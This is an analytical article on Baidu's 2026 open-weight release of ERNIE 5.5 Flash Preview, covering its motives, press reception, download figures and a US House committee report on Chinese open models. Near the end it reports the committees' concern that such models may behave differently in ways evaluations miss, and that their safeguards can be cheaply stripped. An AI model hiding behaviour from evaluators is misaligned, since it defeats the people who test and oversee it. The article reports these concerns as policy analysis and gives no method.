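Although the two releases carry the same label, Baidu was in some ways less open in 2026 than in 2025. It published one model size instead of five, and that model is smaller than the largest ERNIE 4.5 model. It also put the Base model under special terms and held back the much larger ERNIE 5.0.

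Baidu released the weights for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview 13 days after its API launch, compared with 106 days for ERNIE 4.5. The shorter wait makes the Preview more useful to developers, because open models go out of date within months.

Baidu resumed opening its general-purpose language models after a year's pause, starting with an efficient one. This is compatible with part of Li's 2024 argument, because a company can believe that its most capable model should earn money and still give away a smaller one, particularly if rivals already give away models of that size.

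### Whether a larger ERNIE 5.5 will be open

Baidu hasn't said whether it would open a larger ERNIE 5.5. If it releases one, closed weights seem more likely. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 closed, and the argument about revenue applies most strongly to the model that customers will pay the most for. Few customers could run such a model themselves anyway, since one with 2.4 trillion parameters would need well over a terabyte of memory even in a 4-bit format.

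There are some reasons to expect the opposite. Li's comment to investors in 2025 was about opening the *best* models. Sun Tianxiang, who took over Baidu's foundation model department in July 2026 according to 雷峰网, previously led work on MOSS, one of the first open Chinese models in the style of ChatGPT. But a department head may not have the final say, and Sun has made no public statement about a larger model's weights.

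The finished version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash will probably be open too, though Baidu hasn't promised this. Baidu has already released the Preview under Apache 2.0, so closing the final version would annoy developers, who would still have a very similar model.

### Why Baidu opened this model

Baidu's stated reason is to help developers, and on its page for the Base it says it hopes the release "spares more developers the cost of large-scale pre-training". The saving is real, since pre-training took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate given earlier. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 1.9 million hours, costing about 39 million yuan at 20 yuan an hour. That figure excludes attention computation, failed experiments, data and salaries. Baidu's explanation does not mention what the company gets in return.

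ChinaTechNews cites unnamed "industry observers" who see the release as a response to competition in China, especially from DeepSeek. Anonymous observers are weak evidence, but the timing of the change in 2025, Li's own remarks about DeepSeek and the market for models of this size all support their view. 智东西 lists the models Baidu chose to compare with its Base.

| Base model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
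|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 280 billion | 14 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 295 billion | 21 billion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 310 billion | 15 billion |

In 2024 Li opposed adding another open model partly because there were already so many. By 2026 that was a reason to open this one, because developers who can download several good models of about 300 billion parameters have little reason to build on a closed model of the same size unless it is clearly better or cheaper. The Preview also competes with open models from Z.ai and Alibaba.

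**Developer adoption.** Li gave this reason in 2025. Wider adoption could help ERNIE, which 雷峰网 says started early and built up a lot of experience but had too little presence and never met expectations. Developers who try an open model may write tools for it, publish their own versions, or recommend it to their employers. The release makes all of this easier, but it is too early to tell whether developers will do it.

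Baidu may have released the model to increase cloud sales. Nobody at the company has publicly given this reason, but it fits Baidu's accounts. Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) summarises the results for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September.

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 30.8 billion yuan | −1% |
| AI cloud infrastructure | 8.2 billion yuan | +94% |
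| AI applications | 2.6 billion yuan | About level |
| AI-native marketing services | 2.4 billion yuan | −15% |

These figures imply that revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose by about 4 billion yuan from a year earlier, while all other revenue fell by about 16%. GPU rental revenue nearly tripled. External customers' spending on tokens through Qianfan rose by 1,159%, although Yicai doesn't give the amount and it may have started very low. Li called AI cloud infrastructure the main driver of growth in Baidu's general business, in a statement quoted in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

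Open weights could increase these sales because most companies don't own servers that can run the Preview. Those that like it may rent servers from Baidu or use the model through Qianfan, and those that want to train it further need even more computing power. They could also choose another cloud company, since others may host the same weights. The growth came before the release, so it may explain why Baidu might want to attract cloud customers, but it isn't evidence that opening the model attracts them.

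Baidu also has a newer way to profit from other companies' models, a marketplace called 词元所. 杨 reports that more than 100 suppliers applied to join on its first day, and that more than 1,000 customers signed up. A company that runs a marketplace loses less when customers choose another company's model, provided they buy it there.

Two US House committees describe the open-weight distribution of Chinese models as a deliberate government strategy "to expand global dependence". Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

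That policy may well encourage companies to publish models, for instance through subsidies or official approval, but competition explains Baidu's decisions better. A strategy of spreading Chinese models abroad doesn't explain why Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5, kept ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 closed, and then opened only a smaller model. The report's opening pages discuss DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) but not Baidu.

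Competition and adoption are the best-supported explanations because Li linked them when Baidu first changed its policy. They are hard to separate, since Baidu wants developers to adopt ERNIE instead of its rivals' models. Baidu probably hopes to make money from the release through cloud sales.

### Reception in the press

Chinese coverage was mostly favourable, but some of it evidently came from one supplied text. 爱范儿 and 紫牛新闻 published almost identical reports about three hours apart on 24 November, both ending with the same sentence about developers around the world adapting the model to their own business. Such reports show that Baidu's publicity reached readers, but they are not evidence that several journalists independently liked the model.

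钛媒体 ran its own test of the model and was enthusiastic. Its writer describes Baidu as a pioneer of Chinese AI that is back in the main competition after some setbacks, especially in coding. ERNIE was once known as the "strongest humanities student" for its writing, but the writer now considers it an all-rounder. He or she also praises Apache 2.0 as the friendliest license for commercial users.

雷峰网 was more cautious. It asked whether ERNIE's effort to catch up was solid enough, and warned that one successful game can't show how reliably the model performs. It still liked the low price and the idea of turning visual faults into tests that a program can check.

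Outside China, the release received less attention. TechNode published three factual paragraphs without judging the model. ChinaTechNews focused on the change of strategy and repeated Baidu's favourable scores for the Base, but noted that the Base trailed DeepSeek's model slightly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. In Japan, Local Model Watch treated the Preview as a practical option for people who run their own models.

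### Early interest from developers

The only dated download figures are from 5 November, within hours of the Base model's release. They come from a saved copy of Baidu's Hugging Face collection.

| Repository | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (FP8) | 13 | 170 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base-BF16 | 11 | 35 |

The page doesn't label the numbers, but Hugging Face normally shows downloads first and likes second. The collection as a whole had 23 upvotes.

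A total of 24 downloads means almost nothing after a few hours, though it would be a very poor result after a month. The site's download counter lags, and the files are so large that many people would wait for a reason to download them. The likes show that some developers noticed the release at once, but not that anyone ran the model.

These figures also don't cover the Preview, and news reports on its release don't give a download count. A later count would be hard to interpret, because a company may download the same files to dozens of servers, or download them once and serve thousands of people. Published fine-tuned versions and offers from other hosting companies would be better signs of use.

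### The House report and American users

On 20 November 2026, four days before Baidu published the Preview's weights, two Republican House committee chairmen released their report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They were Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a page announcing the findings.

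The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that companies choose such models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Baidu advertises the Preview as having much the same strengths, so it could appeal to the same companies.

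Smalley reports that the chairmen make 12 recommendations. Some could directly affect who can use the Preview in the United States:

- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work
- bar them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- introduce an "AI bill of materials", presumably a list of the models inside a product
- set a standard for where models come from

The report's proposals do not change the law. An American start-up could still download the Preview after 20 November, and the proposed bans, as Smalley describes them, would not cover its ordinary commercial work. A federal contractor, or an electricity company that wants an agent to help run its grid, has more reason to hesitate because it might have to remove the model later if Congress or the government adopts the recommendations.

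Companies that sell software to such customers could be affected too. For example, a firm that runs an online contract-review service could have to disclose in a mandatory bill of materials that it uses the Preview, even though Apache 2.0 doesn't require this disclosure. Customers with government contracts might then have to stop using the service. Baidu's licence can't override restrictions in those contracts, because it grants only Baidu's permission.

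Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Baidu can't send updates to a downloaded model, and a company that runs one through a standard inference engine can often switch to another after adjusting and retesting its software. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take "months of work", while removing foreign technology in the earlier cases took years.

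They argue more convincingly that models are hard to trace. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. Apache 2.0 does little to prevent this because the notices it requires can easily go unread.

Self-hosting doesn't address all of the committees' concerns. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. No published result confirms or rules out such a problem in the Preview.

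The chairmen also worry about hacking. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open Zhipu model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The same is probably true of the Preview, though it is unknown how much the model would then help an attacker.

The chairmen also warn about dependence. They say some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Neither would affect copies of the Preview that people already have under Apache 2.0, but future ERNIE models could have stricter terms, and companies that expect regular free upgrades would need to plan for that possibility.

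Some in Washington want to compete with Chinese models as well as restrict them. The House report recommends an American open-weight initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies under cost pressure would ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If so, warnings alone will have little effect on the Preview's use, which will depend largely on whether American developers offer an equally good model at a similar price.
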